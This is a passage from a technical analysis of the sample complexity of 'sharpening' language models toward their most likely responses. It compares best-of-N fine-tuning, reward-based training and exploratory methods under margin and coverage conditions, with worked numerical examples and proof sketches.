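Huang and colleagues consider some dependence on the margin natural for reinforcement learning methods, since these optimise the reward and the margin relates the reward to sharpening. But they add that "it is not clear if the precise dependence we pay is necessary", and say the guarantee may be somewhat pessimistic.

Theorem 4.2 is an upper bound, so it shows that a certain number of draws is enough, but not that the algorithm fails with fewer. Proving failure would require constructing base models with smaller and smaller margins on which the algorithm, given fewer than about 1/γ² draws, returns a model that is not sharpened. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound using a construction in which the best response on each difficult prompt is about twice as likely as any other, however many responses there are, and the difficulty is finding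 it at all. The margin stays at about 1, so the result cannot show how the number of draws changes as the margin shrinks. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a lower bound with the same kind of construction and also fixes its margin parameter, at 1/2.

A squared dependence on accuracy is unavoidable in some related problems. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies KL-regularised learning in Markov decision processes, where a learner makes a sequence of choices in a changing environment. To come within ε of the best possible value, any algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(ε · max{ε, β}) samples, which is 1/ε² when β is smaller than ε. If the target for the reward gap is γδε and β is of similar size or smaller, a bound of this form would again give 1/(γ²δ²ε²). However, the proof relies on problems that differ by a small amount Δ and take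 on the order of 1/Δ² samples to tell apart, whereas in sharpening one exact reading can reveal a difference of any size.

With this fact, γ can be removed from the number of draws in the theorem's own setting, under the same assumptions and without using the reward gap. As before, the trained model is wrong on at most a fraction q = log(|Π|/ρ)/n of all pairs. On every other pair, the ratio of its probability to that of π*_β is the same for both responses. So on each prompt this ratio is constant outside an exceptional set of responses, which the base model draws with average probability at most q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the trained model and π*_β each give exceptional responses with average probability at most √(C_conc · q). On each prompt, the trained model's probabilities for all other responses are a constant multiple of those under π*_β.

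Now choose β small enough for π*_β to give argmax responses a probability of at least 1 − δ/2 on every prompt. The trained model can then fail only on prompts where the two models' probabilities of exceptional responses add up to more than δ/2. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, the share of such prompts is at most (4/δ) · √(C_conc · q). This is no greater than ε once

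n ≥ 16 · C_conc · log(|Π| / ρ) / (δ² ε²)

This bound no longer contains the margin, which affects only the choice of β. The factor 1/γ² is therefore an artefact of the proof when the class is finite, the log-probabilities are exact and the fit is perfect.

To see why, suppose that in the running example Π contains only π*_β, with β = 0.0045, and a rival that overstates the runner-up's self-reward by 0.02. The rival ranks the runner-up above the leading response and produces it about 90% of the time. The error shows up in any pair where exactly one response is the runner-up, which is 18% of pairs. After 50 pairs, the chance that the algorithm has not ruled out the rival is about 1 in 20,000. If the leading response had a probability of 0.1001 instead of 0.101, the margin would be ten times smaller, and so would the error of a correspondingly closer rival. Almost the same share of pairs would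 reveal that error, yet the bound in Theorem 4.2 would be a hundred times larger.

Neural networks do not form a finite class, since their weights can vary almost continuously. Huang and colleagues state that their results extend to infinite classes by standard arguments, which usually replace the class with a fine grid of models. This works here for classes with a fixed number of bounded parameters. As the margin shrinks, the range of parameters must grow to include π*_β, but this typically increases the number of draws only by a factor of order log(1/γ).

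The assumption of a perfect fit is harder to give up. Real training stops at some positive loss, so the size of an error matters as well as its presence. In the small case above, the rival's average loss over all pairs is about 0.00007, compared with 6.8 for the base model. An optimiser that removed 99.99% of the base model's loss could still produce a model that nearly always gives the runner-up. The loss gap between the right model and such a rival shrinks as γ², so a smaller margin requires more precise training even when it does not require more draws.

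## Why best-of-N selection needs no margin

Best-of-N selection draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest likelihood, so only the order of the likelihoods matters. If the draws include an argmax response, selection keeps it, whether the runner-up is half as likely or 99.9% as likely. Selection fails only when none of the N draws is an argmax response. Huang and colleagues make this point right after introducing the margin condition, and their guarantee for SFT-Sharpening does not use the condition.

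The objective of RLHF-Sharpening, by contrast, is an average of self-rewards, so the size of the gaps between them matters. Replacing the log-probability with its cube, for example, would change that average, but best-of-N would still select the same responses because cubing preserves order.

### The chance of missing the argmax response

Let p* be the probability of the argmax response on some prompt, or the total probability of all argmax responses if several tie. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p*, and the draws are independent, so

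probability that best-of-N fails = (1 − p*)^N

Since 1 − p* is at most e^(−p*), the failure probability is at most e^(−N·p*). It is therefore no greater than ρ once

N ≥ log(1/ρ) / p*

This is Proposition C.1 in the preprint, and the two steps above are its whole proof.

In the running example, p* is 0.101. For a failure probability of at most 5%, the proposition requires log(20)/0.101 = 29.7 draws, so 30 are enough. The exact success rate with 30 draws is 95.9%. If the runner-up's probability rises from 0.100 to 0.10099, with the difference taken from the 799 unlikely responses, the margin falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001, but 30 draws still succeed 95.9% of the time.

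Huang and colleagues state the proposition more generally, for the set of responses whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the maximum. If 90% of the maximum is good enough, the second most likely response also counts as a success. The top two responses have a combined probability of 0.201, so 15 draws are enough.

A very large number of near-ties can still increase the number of draws best-of-N needs, but only by lowering p*, the probability of the leading response. When 1,000 responses are almost equally likely, none can have a probability much above 0.001, and best-of-N needs about 3,000 draws to succeed 95% of the time. It needs just as many when the leading response has probability 0.001 and every other response is far less likely.

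We can also work out how often best-of-N keeps each of the other responses. Rank the responses from most to least likely, and let S_k be the total probability of the k-th response and all those below it. The kept response ranks k-th or lower exactly when all N draws do, which has probability S_k^N. Best-of-N therefore keeps the k-th response with probability

S_k^N − S_(k+1)^N

With 30 draws in the running example, this comes to 0.959 for the leading response, 0.040 for the runner-up and 0.001 for all the others together. Selection turns a 1% difference in probability into odds of 24 to 1. The power distribution needs an exponent of about 320 to produce the same odds, or about 32,000 if the runner-up's probability is 0.10099.

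The selection step produces this amplification, not the supervised training that follows it. Tomihari and Sato's power self-distillation also uses supervised training, but on samples from the power distribution. A model that imitates those samples perfectly only reproduces that distribution's odds, which stay close to even in the running example unless the exponent is very large.

The argument also extends beyond likelihoods. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses best-of-N with any reward between 0 and 1 and compares it with a reference model that performs the task well. Let Cov_M be the probability that a response from the reference model is at least M times as likely under that model as under the base model. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M · log(1/ε), best-of-N's expected reward is at most Cov_M + ε below the reference model's. This result does not depend on the gap between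 the best and second-best reward. A companion result shows that good coverage is also necessary, in the sense that when coverage is poor, best-of-N falls short for some reward with values 0 and 1.

The bound applies to sharpening if the reference model always gives the argmax response and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. Cov_M is then the share of prompts on which p* is at most 1/M. The bound has one term for prompts where the argmax response is too rare and another for the chance that no sample is the argmax response on the remaining prompts.

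### What fine-tuning learns

SFT-Sharpening repeats the selection on n prompts and trains a model to imitate the kept responses. Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues shows when this works. It assumes that the model class Π contains the best-of-N distribution, meaning the model whose single draws have the same probabilities as best-of-N selection from the base model. Pick a number N* and draw N = N* · log(2/δ) responses to each prompt. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

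share of prompts on which the trained model fails ≲ log(|Π|/ρ) / (δ · n) + C_cov / N*

where failing again means giving argmax responses a total probability of less than 1 − δ. More prompts reduce the first term, and more responses per prompt reduce the second.

The proof measures how well the trained model imitates best-of-N by the Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over responses, its square is

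D²(P, Q) = sum over y of (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

which is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they have no response in common.

A standard result on maximum likelihood bounds this distance, and a short argument explains why. Take a model π in Π whose squared distance from the best-of-N distribution, averaged over prompts, is d. For a random training example, consider the square root of the probability under π divided by the probability under best-of-N. Expanding the square in the definition of D² shows that the average of this quantity is at most 1 − d/2. Multiplied over n independent examples, the average is at most (1 − d/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nd/2). Training can only select π if π makes the data at least as likely as the best-of-N distribution does, which means that the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−nd/2). Allowing for |Π|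 candidate models, the selected model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

average squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/ρ) / n

The proof next separates the prompts with good coverage from the rest. If p* is at least 1/N* on a prompt, best-of-N misses the argmax response there with probability at most (1 − 1/N*)^N, which is at most δ/2 by the choice of N. The proof counts the remaining prompts, where 1/p* exceeds N*, as failures. Since the average of 1/p* is C_cov, Markov's inequality limits their share to C_cov/N*.

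Now suppose that the trained model fails on a prompt with good coverage. It gives more than δ of its probability to responses other than the argmax response, while best-of-N gives them at most δ/2. Merging responses into two groups, argmax responses and all others, cannot increase the Hellinger distance. The squared distance on this prompt is therefore at least

(√δ − √(δ/2))² ≈ 0.086 · δ

Dividing the bound on the average squared distance by this amount shows that the fraction of prompts with such failures is at most about 23 · log(|Π|/ρ) / (δn). Adding the prompts with poor coverage gives the theorem.

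The proof groups the runner-up with the 799 unlikely responses and counts returning any of them as the same mistake. No step compares the self-rewards of two responses. In the reward-based proof, returning the runner-up was the mistake that lost the least self-reward, and that proof needed the margin to put a lower bound on the loss.

The choice of distance affects the dependence on δ. The two models' probabilities of missing the argmax response differ by at least δ/2, and a proof that used the square of this difference would have a factor of 1/δ² in the number of prompts. The square roots in the Hellinger distance magnify differences between small probabilities, which reduces the factor to 1/δ.

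### The cost beside that of reward-based training

To bring the share of failures below ε, it is enough to make each of the two terms at most ε/2. This requires a number of prompts n of order log(|Π|/ρ) / (δε) and a number of responses per prompt N of order C_cov · log(1/δ) / ε. The total number of draws is

m = O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ ε²) )

The table sets this beside the bound for reward-based training from Theorem 4.2.

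| | SFT-Sharpening | RLHF-Sharpening, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | does not appear | 1/γ² |
| Coverage | C_cov | C_conc, which must hold for every model in Π |
| Size of the model class | log \|Π\| | log³ \|Π\| |
| Number of possible responses | does not appear | inside the cubed logarithm, through C_loss |
| Dependence on δ | log(1/δ)/δ | 1/δ² |
| Dependence on ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Responses per prompt | order of C_cov · log(1/δ)/ε | 2 |
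| Model that Π must contain | the best-of-N distribution | the power distribution π*_β |

SFT-Sharpening has the better bound in every row that affects the total number of draws except ε, where the bounds tie. When δ is constant, its bound also matches the lower bound for methods of this kind up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the factor 1/δ is necessary, but consider it unimportant in practice because δ only has to be below 1/2.

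However, the table compares two upper bounds, and the factor 1/γ² is partly an artefact of the proof of Theorem 4.2. The more certain advantage of best-of-N is that training doesn't have to be so precise.

A rival model could have the same probabilities as best-of-30 in the running example, but with the two leading responses swapped. The fine-tuning loss is the average negative log-probability of the kept response. The rival's loss is 2.9 higher than the correct model's, while the base model's is only 2.1 higher, so any training that improves on the base model even slightly rules out this rival. In reward-based training, the comparable rival had almost no loss, and even less with a smaller margin, whereas the 2.9 difference here barely changes with the margin.

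The proof of Theorem 4.1 can allow for imperfect training in the same way. The average squared Hellinger distance is at most the trained model's expected loss minus that of the best-of-N distribution. For example, if this difference is 0.001 when training ends and δ is 0.4, the trained model fails on at most about 3% of prompts with good coverage, regardless of the margin.

The number of responses per prompt explains much of the difference between the methods. In the running example, a pair of responses includes the leading response 19% of the time and both leading responses only 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on the better response of each pair would therefore produce a model that gives the leading response about 19% of the time, even with unlimited prompts. A batch of 30 includes both leading responses 92% of the time, and selection then compares them directly.

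Reward-based training needs only pairs of responses because it uses the size of the difference in self-reward. That difference is 4.615 between the leading response and an unlikely one, and 4.605 between the runner-up and an unlikely one. A model that fits both numbers exactly must rank the leading response above the runner-up, even if the two never occur in the same pair. But this ranking depends on a difference of 0.01, so small errors in fitting either number can reverse it. Huang and colleagues mention as a drawback of SFT-Sharpening that it may ignore useful information in the self-reward. It ignores the sizes of these differences, and for the same reason it needs no margin.

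### Choosing the number of draws prompt by prompt

Using the same N for every prompt can waste many draws. In the running example, where ε = 0.05, δ = 0.4 and C_cov = 9.9, the proof sets N* to about 400 and N to about 640 responses per prompt. These values are so large because p* could be far below 0.101 on some prompts. If p* were known to be 0.101 on every prompt, N* = 10 and N = 17 would be enough.

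Huang and colleagues therefore analyse an adaptive version of SFT-Sharpening, which draws responses one at a time and stops after k draws as soon as

k · (highest probability seen so far) ≥ log(2/δ)

It keeps the most likely response seen up to that point and fine-tunes on the kept responses as before.

This rule never uses p*, yet it guarantees enough draws. Assume for simplicity that the argmax response is unique. No response has a probability above p*, so the condition cannot hold until k is at least log(2/δ)/p*. By Proposition C.1, the chance that the argmax response has not appeared by then is at most δ/2. Any draws after that can only lower this chance. Nor does the rule run on for much longer than necessary, because once k has reached log(2/δ)/p*, it stops as soon as the argmax response has appeared. The average number of draws on a prompt is therefore at most

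(1 + log(2/δ)) / p*

In the running example with δ = 0.4, log(2/δ) is 1.61. If the leading response appears in the first 16 draws, the rule stops at 16. If only the runner-up has appeared, 16 · 0.100 = 1.6 is just below the threshold, so the rule stops at 17. If only unlikely responses have appeared, sampling continues until the leading response or the runner-up appears, or until it reaches 1,610 draws.

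A margin can make the adaptive rule somewhat more accurate, but the guarantee does not depend on it. In a near-tie, if the runner-up has been drawn but the leading response has not, the highest probability seen is so close to the maximum that the rule stops almost as early as it would have with the leading response. It therefore selects the wrong response about 15% of the time. If the runner-up had a probability of 0.05 instead, the rule would continue to 33 draws in that situation, and the error rate would fall to about 3%. The error rate never exceeds δ/2, which is 20% here, however close the runner-up is.

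With this rule, the kept response is an argmax response with probability at least 1 − δ/2 on every prompt, so the proof no longer has to give up on prompts with poor coverage. The term C_cov/N* disappears, and with it one factor of 1/ε. Theorem D.1 gives an average total cost of

m = O( C̄_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ ε) )

where C̄_cov is the average over prompts of one over the highest probability of any single response. The theorem assumes that Π contains the distribution of responses that the adaptive rule keeps. The cost can fall below the lower bound for SFT-Sharpening because that lower bound applies only to methods that draw the same number of responses to every prompt.

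For example, suppose p* is 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 0.001 on the other 10%, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4. The trained model is allowed to fail on at most half of the difficult prompts, so a fixed N must be large enough for them. The proof requires N* to be at least 1/p*, which here means about 1,600 draws on every prompt. The adaptive rule uses about four draws on most of the easy prompts and an average of at most about 1,800 on the difficult ones. Its overall average is below 190.

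When the argmax response is unique, C̄_cov equals C_cov, but ties make it larger. If ten responses tie at 0.01 each, a single draw hits one of them 10% of the time, and 17 draws would be enough for δ = 0.4. The adaptive rule draws at least 161, because the highest probability it can find is 0.01 and it doesn't account for the other nine responses. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rule's dependence on C̄_cov is unavoidable.

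### What the argument relies on

The argument depends on exact likelihoods, which sample-and-evaluate access provides, so the learner always ranks the draws correctly. An error of 0.01 in one log-probability would be enough to reverse the order of the two leading responses in the running example, and drawing more responses would not correct it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar limit for best-of-N in general, where a larger N improves final answers only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selection method is reliable. For sharpening, selecting by the base model's likelihood is perfectly reliable because the same likelihood defines success.

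The batch must also be large enough to contain the argmax response. Proposition C.1 is of little use when p* is 10^−20, which may well be the case for a long response with many possible wordings. A single prompt would then require about 3 × 10^20 draws for a 95% chance of drawing the argmax response, even if that response were twice as likely as any other.

Finally, SFT-Sharpening needs a model class that can represent the best-of-N distribution, but running best-of-N on the base model for each response does not. In the two-token example described earlier, the base model produces the argmax response with probability at least 1/6, so 30 draws find it more than 99% of the time. No model in that example's class gives the argmax response a probability above 1/2, so fine-tuning within the class can't produce a model that does as well in one draw.

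A class suitable for reward-based training may not be suitable for SFT-Sharpening. The class of all distributions obtained by raising the base model's probabilities to some power contains π*_β for every β. In the running example, it does not contain the best-of-30 distribution, because no single exponent matches all the odds. The odds between the two leading responses require an exponent of about 320, while those between the leading response and any one of the 799 unlikely responses require about 2.9.

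Near-ties may also make the best-of-N distribution harder to represent, although the bound does not reflect this. Suppose a small change to the prompt in the running example reverses the order of the two leading responses. Best-of-30 then switches from giving the first response 96% of the time to giving the second 96% of the time. A model that imitates best-of-N has to switch at the right prompts, even though the base model's probabilities hardly change there. The theorem assumes that Π contains such a model, and log |Π| depends only on the number of models in Π. Reward-based training requires the class to contain a similar model, because with a small β the power distribution switches almost as abruptly.

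## What a large margin buys and what it does not

A large margin allows reward-based training to use a larger β and makes a larger reward gap acceptable. It does not make the argmax response easier to find, because that depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that every sample-and-evaluate method needs many samples when coverage is poor, even if the margin is at least 1. They also show that a method that explores can avoid this requirement if the model class has enough structure.

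### Margin and coverage

The margin compares the argmax response with the runner-up, while coverage depends on the argmax response's own probability, p*. Either can be good while the other is poor, as the table illustrates with four base models on a single prompt. The last column lists the β at which the argmax response has probability 0.9 under the power distribution π*_β.

| Response probabilities | Margin | Average wait, 1/p* | Draws for best-of-N to succeed 95% of the time | β needed |
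|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, and 500 at 0.001 | 499 | 2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.5, 0.495, and 5 at 0.001 | 0.01 | 2 | 5 | 0.0046 |
| 0.002, and 998 at 0.001 | 1 | 500 | 1,497 | 0.082 |
| 0.00101, 998 at 0.001, and one at 0.00099 | 0.01 | 990 | 2,965 | 0.0011 |

The first two models are equally easy for best-of-N, but the second needs a β about 600 times smaller. In the third, the argmax response is twice as likely as any other but turns up only once in 500 draws on average. The fourth model's margin is 100 times smaller than the third's, but best-of-N needs only twice as many draws because p* is half as large.

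The two quantities do constrain each other at the extremes. If p* is above 1/2, the runner-up has a probability of at most 1 − p*, so the margin is at least (2p* − 1)/(1 − p*). For p* = 0.6, this is 0.5. In the other direction, the other |Y| − 1 responses must hold all the remaining probability, which means that

p* ≥ (1 + γ) / (|Y| + γ)

For language models, even a large margin puts almost no constraint on p*. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so a margin of one million guarantees only that p* is at least about 10^−464.

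### Why every sampling method needs coverage

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues gives a lower bound on the number of draws. Its proof uses a set of base models with one common prompt and d rare ones. The common prompt has probability 1 − Δ, and every model always gives the same response to it. Each rare prompt has probability Δ/d.

Each rare prompt has M possible responses. One of them, the secret response, has probability 2/M, and each of the others has probability (M − 2)/(M(M − 1)), just below 1/M. Any of the M responses can be the secret one, independently for each prompt, so the class contains M^d models and log |Π| = d · log M. The learner knows the whole construction except which responses are secret. The margin is M/(M − 2), slightly above 1.

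With this margin, a single reading of 2/M identifies the secret response, but a reading of any other response rules out only that response. The secret response is equally likely to be any of the responses not yet drawn until the learner draws it, and if at least two remain, any guess is wrong at least half the time. The learner therefore needs on the order of M draws on most of the rare prompts.

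Prompts arrive at random, so each rare prompt receives on average a share Δ/d of the m draws. For this to be of order M, m must be of order dM/Δ. The proof sets Δ = 16ε, so that a model that fails on at most a fraction ε of all prompts can fail on at most one sixteenth of the rare ones. It also sets M to be of order C/ε, where C is the desired coverage coefficient. C_cov is then of order C, because the common prompt contributes 1 − Δ to it and the rare prompts contribute ΔM/2. Any method that gives the argmax response a probability above 1/2 on all but a fraction ε of prompts, for every base model in the class, must therefore make at least

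m ≳ C · log |Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

draws.

With M = 1,000, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, for example, Δ is 0.16 and C_cov is about 81. The secret response to a rare prompt appears once in 500 draws on average, and collecting 500 draws on each rare prompt takes about 31,000 draws in total. The common prompt, where there is nothing to learn, accounts for 84% of them. Theorem D.2 gives a lower bound with a factor of 1/ε instead of 1/ε² for learners that choose how many responses to draw after seeing each prompt.

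A larger margin would not change the conclusion. If the secret response had probability 0.002 and about a billion others had 10^−9 each, the margin would be about two million, but the secret response would still turn up on average once in 500 draws. The problem is hard because the probability of one response is almost no use for predicting the probabilities of the others. It can be much easier in a model class where responses are related to each other.

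### How exploration works

Xie and colleagues introduced Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) in 2024 for learning from comparisons between responses. It draws responses from both the model under training and the base model. As with ordinary DPO, the number of samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Huang and colleagues again avoid this growth by using the exact rewards.

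Their version starts with the base model as its current model and an empty dataset, and then repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. Take a prompt x, draw a response y from the current model and draw a response y′ from the base model.
2. Read off log π_base for both responses and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the next current model by minimising, over all models π in Π, the sum over the dataset of

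α · log π(y′ | x) + ( [r_π(y | x) − r_π(y′ | x)] − [log π_base(y | x) − log π_base(y′ | x)] )²

At the end, the algorithm returns the one of its models with the highest KL-regularised reward, which it can estimate on separate data. Huang and colleagues print a minus sign before the squared term, but their proof uses a plus sign.

The squared term is the loss from offline RLHF-Sharpening, where r_π is the implied reward of π. The first term is an exploration bonus with strength α > 0. It favours models that make the base model's usual responses unlikely. Such a model must put its probability on other responses, and in the next round the algorithm samples one of those and computes its self-reward. If the self-reward is low, the squared term penalises models that favour that response.

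Suppose there are a trillion ordinary responses, all equally likely, and one special response that is 1,000 times as likely as each of them. The margin is 999, but the special response turns up only about once in a billion draws. Suppose also that the models in Π differ only in the probability they give the special response, and that each gives all ordinary responses equal probability. In the first round, both draws are almost certainly ordinary, and every model in Π fits them perfectly, so the bonus selects the model that gives the special response most often. If Π allows that probability to be close to 1, the second round almost certainly draws the special response. We can then tell from its self-reward how much more likely it is than an ordinary response. With a small α, the next model is close to π*_β after a total of four draws. Regression on pairs from the base model would provide no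 information about the special response until it turned up by chance.

Exploration succeeds so quickly here because the class leaves only one response to test. In the construction behind Theorem 3.1, however, any of the M responses could be the secret one. Even a learner that could look up any response's probability would have to test them one by one, which takes about M/2 tests on average. Huang and colleagues therefore expect that coverage remains necessary in the worst case for learners of this kind.

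### Measuring the difficulty of exploration

The sequential extrapolation coefficient, SEC(Π), measures how hard the model class Π is to explore. In a sequence of T models from Π, each model has a ratio. The numerator is the square of the average error of the model's implied reward on its own responses. The denominator is the sum of its mean squared errors on the responses of each earlier model, or a fixed minimum if that sum is smaller. Both errors are in the reward difference between a response and a base-model response. SEC(Π) is the largest sum of these ratios over all such sequences.

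A ratio is large when a model fits the earlier responses well but is badly wrong about its own responses. If the rewards of M responses are unrelated within the class, this can happen about M times, with each model favouring a different response. If d numbers determine all the rewards, it can happen only about d times, apart from a logarithmic factor, because the earlier responses soon determine the rest. For some classes, SEC(Π) is as large as C_conc, so exploration does not improve the bound.

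Theorem 4.3 assumes the margin condition, a limit R_max on the size of the log-probabilities, and a class that contains π*_β for the β given below. Under these assumptions, XPO produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model with probability at least 1 − ρ after

m = Õ( SEC(Π) · log(|Π|/ρ) / (γ² δ² ε²) )

draws. No coverage coefficient appears. The formal version in the appendix has two more factors, R_max² and log²(|Y|/δ), which the short statement leaves out. For the 100-token responses considered earlier, each of them is over a million. These factors can still grow only polynomially with the length of the response, whereas C_cov can grow exponentially.

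### What the margin does in this bound

The margin enters Theorem 4.3 through the rule for β that appeared earlier:

β = γ / (2 · log(2|Y|/δ))

If β satisfies e^(γ/(2β)) = 2|Y|/δ, then for margins up to 1 the argmax response is at least 2|Y|/δ times as likely under π*_β as any response outside the argmax set. There are fewer than |Y| such responses, so their total probability is at most δ/2.

With δ = 0.2, the rule gives β = 0.054 for the third model in the table. This is fairly close to the required 0.082 because all 998 other responses are exactly at the margin.

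The factor 1/γ² arises differently here than in Theorem 4.2. The proof starts from an exact identity for the trained model π̂:

shortfall in KL-regularised reward = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*_β)

The shortfall shrinks as 1/√T. To guarantee a sharpened model, the proof requires the KL divergence to be at most εδ/12, so the shortfall must be at most βεδ/12. The number of rounds T therefore grows as 1/(β²ε²δ²), and because β is proportional to γ, T grows as 1/γ². A small KL divergence implies a small Hellinger distance, and the rest of the proof is similar to the one for SFT-Sharpening.

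The formal theorem assumes γ is below 1, so margins above 1 do not improve the bound further, although the true β needed may still grow.

### Responses on a sphere

Theorem 4.4 applies the result to linear softmax models. In these models, every response has a known feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers with length at most 1 as a vector. A model has a parameter vector θ, of length at most B, and gives responses probabilities proportional to

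exp(⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩)

where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. If the base model has parameter vector θ*, then π*_β has the vector (1 + 1/β)θ*, which the class contains if B is large enough. SEC(Π) is of order d, apart from logarithms. The number of samples is therefore polynomial in d, B, log |Y|, 1/γ, 1/δ and 1/ε, whatever the coverage.

Example J.1 in the same paper describes a base model with a constant margin and very poor coverage. There is one prompt, and the responses are points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, with any two at least 1/4 apart. Each response is its own feature vector. The base model's parameter θ* is one of these points, y*, so the probability of y is proportional to exp(⟨y, y*⟩).

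The inner product of y* with itself is 1. With any other response y, it is 1 − |y − y*|²/2, which is at most 1 − 1/32. The argmax response is therefore at least e^(1/32) ≈ 1.032 times as likely as any other, and the margin is at least 0.03 in every dimension.

Coverage gets exponentially worse as the dimension grows. Inner products on the unit sphere lie between −1 and 1, so no response is more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another. Therefore, p* is at most 7.4/|Y|. If the sphere is packed until no more points fit, |Y| is greater than 4^(d − 1). For d = 50, that is more than 10^29 responses, and C_cov is more than 10^28.

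SFT-Sharpening needs an exponential number of draws to succeed here. With a million draws per prompt in 50 dimensions, the chance that any of them is y* is less than one in 10^22. Huang and colleagues point out that this failure is not a weakness of the proof, because the best-of-N distribution that fine-tuning imitates is not sharp. XPO needs only a polynomial number of samples for fixed ε and δ.

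The example is weaker evidence for the value of exploration than this comparison suggests. The log-probabilities of two responses differ by ⟨y − y′, θ*⟩, so each difference gives a linear equation for θ*, and d + 1 responses that do not all lie in one hyperplane are enough to calculate θ* exactly. In 50 dimensions, that takes 51 such draws from the base model. The pair regression behind Theorem 4.2 uses the same kind of equation and would typically find (1 + 1/β)θ* after about 50 pairs, even though C_conc makes the bound in its guarantee exponentially large here. The advantage over SFT-Sharpening therefore comes from using the sizes of the self-rewards together with a linear class, which can be done without exploration. Exploration matters more in cases like the special response, where pairs from the base model almost never provide the number needed.

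Huang and colleagues call Theorem 4.4 "quite stylized", since anyone who knew θ* could sharpen the model by rescaling it. They defend the result by arguing that XPO does not know θ* in advance, and that Theorem 4.3 covers any class with a bounded SEC(Π). But Theorem 4.3 takes SEC(Π) as given and does not show that it is small for large neural networks. The class must also contain π*_β, and this condition can fail even for two-token models, as the earlier example showed.

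XPO also needs more access than the sample-and-evaluate framework allows. Some of its responses come from the model under training, so the learner needs π_base(y | x) for responses that the base model did not produce. This is easy when the learner can run the base model on any text, but an interface that reports probabilities only for the base model's own outputs would not be enough.

### The computational cost of exploration

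Theorem 4.3 is about the number of samples and treats the choice of each new model as a single exact step, though that step can take a great deal of computation. The sum over all possible responses cancels in the squared loss, as before, but not in the bonus, because log π(y′ | x) depends on the probability of y′ itself.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study linear softmax models with an external reward, such as a proof checker's verdict. They measure data by the number of reward evaluations and computation by the number of samples drawn from models. Their coverage coefficient is the largest value of π*_β(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts and responses, rather than an average over prompts. When there is one prompt and π*_β nearly always gives a single response, the coefficient is close to 1/p*.

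XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² reward readings in this setting, ignoring a logarithmic factor, however poor the coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework needs a number of draws of at least the order of

min{ coverage coefficient, e^(R_max/β) }

where R_max is now the largest possible reward. This holds even if the algorithm can draw from any model in the class as easily as from the base model. Exploration can therefore replace coverage as far as data are concerned, but not as far as computation is concerned. XPO collects its data with only two draws per round, so in the hard cases the remaining cost must arise when it updates the model.

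Foster and colleagues also show that good coverage is not enough to make methods like XPO efficient. No algorithm that explores only with linear softmax models and returns one at the end can be data-efficient and also run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with the coverage coefficient. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids this limit by doing extra computation with the base model whenever it generates a response. It uses little reward data, and its number of draws is polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the amount of data.

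These results do not carry over directly to sharpening, where the reward is the base model's own log-probability and so is closely tied to the distribution that produces the draws. In the sphere example, θ* = y*, so solving for θ* also gives the argmax response. With other feature vectors, the learner would still have to search a huge set for the highest-scoring response. Foster and colleagues also note that a linear softmax model may have no explicit token-by-token form, even when the base model has one. A learner could then know the sharpened model's parameters but have no quick way to draw from it, which would defeat the purpose of training.

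Further assumptions about what the class can represent can reduce the computation needed. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens by exploring one step at a time. For example, if the base model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 1/2, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−30, although no single token is hard to find.

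Practical methods have moved towards exploration at inference time. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) presents RepExp, a simplified version of a theoretical algorithm for the linear setting that looks for responses with diverse representations. The paper notes that earlier work had adapted exploration bonuses from deep reinforcement learning to language models but, to its authors' knowledge, had not tested whether they reach beyond the base model on reasoning tasks. Tomihari and Sato cite analyses from 2025 in which the gains from reinforcement learning resemble sharpening, with probability concentrating on responses that the base model already supports well. Those gains would depend on good coverage, and they are no evidence that exploration has overcome poor coverage in practice.

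## Weaker forms of the condition

A near-tie between the two most likely responses matters only because the second most likely response is a mistake under the definition of a sharpened model. The margin condition can be weakened by relaxing that definition to accept responses almost as likely as the argmax response, as Huang and colleagues do in their appendix. It can also be weakened by keeping the definition and assuming only that near-ties are rare. Either way, reward-based training no longer needs a margin on every prompt, though its guarantee may then require more draws.

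### Accepting nearly maximal responses

Let τ be a tolerance between 0 and 1. (Huang and colleagues write γ for it, but it is not the margin.) A response y is acceptable if

π_base(y | x) ≥ (1 − τ) · max over y′ of π_base(y′ | x)

A model is (ε, δ, τ)-sharpened if it gives acceptable responses a total probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The matching coverage coefficient, C_cov,τ, is the reciprocal of the base model's total probability of acceptable responses, averaged over prompts. It is never larger than C_cov.

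The main text of the paper states the tolerance differently, requiring log π_base(y | x) to be at least 1 − τ times the highest log-probability. This version fails because log-probabilities are negative. In the running example with τ = 0.02, the highest log-probability is −2.293 and the threshold would be −2.247, which even the argmax response does not reach. Replacing 1 − τ with 1 + τ would make the condition usable, but it would become looser as responses get longer. If the best response had a log-probability of −200, a τ of 0.02 would accept responses up to about 55 times less likely.

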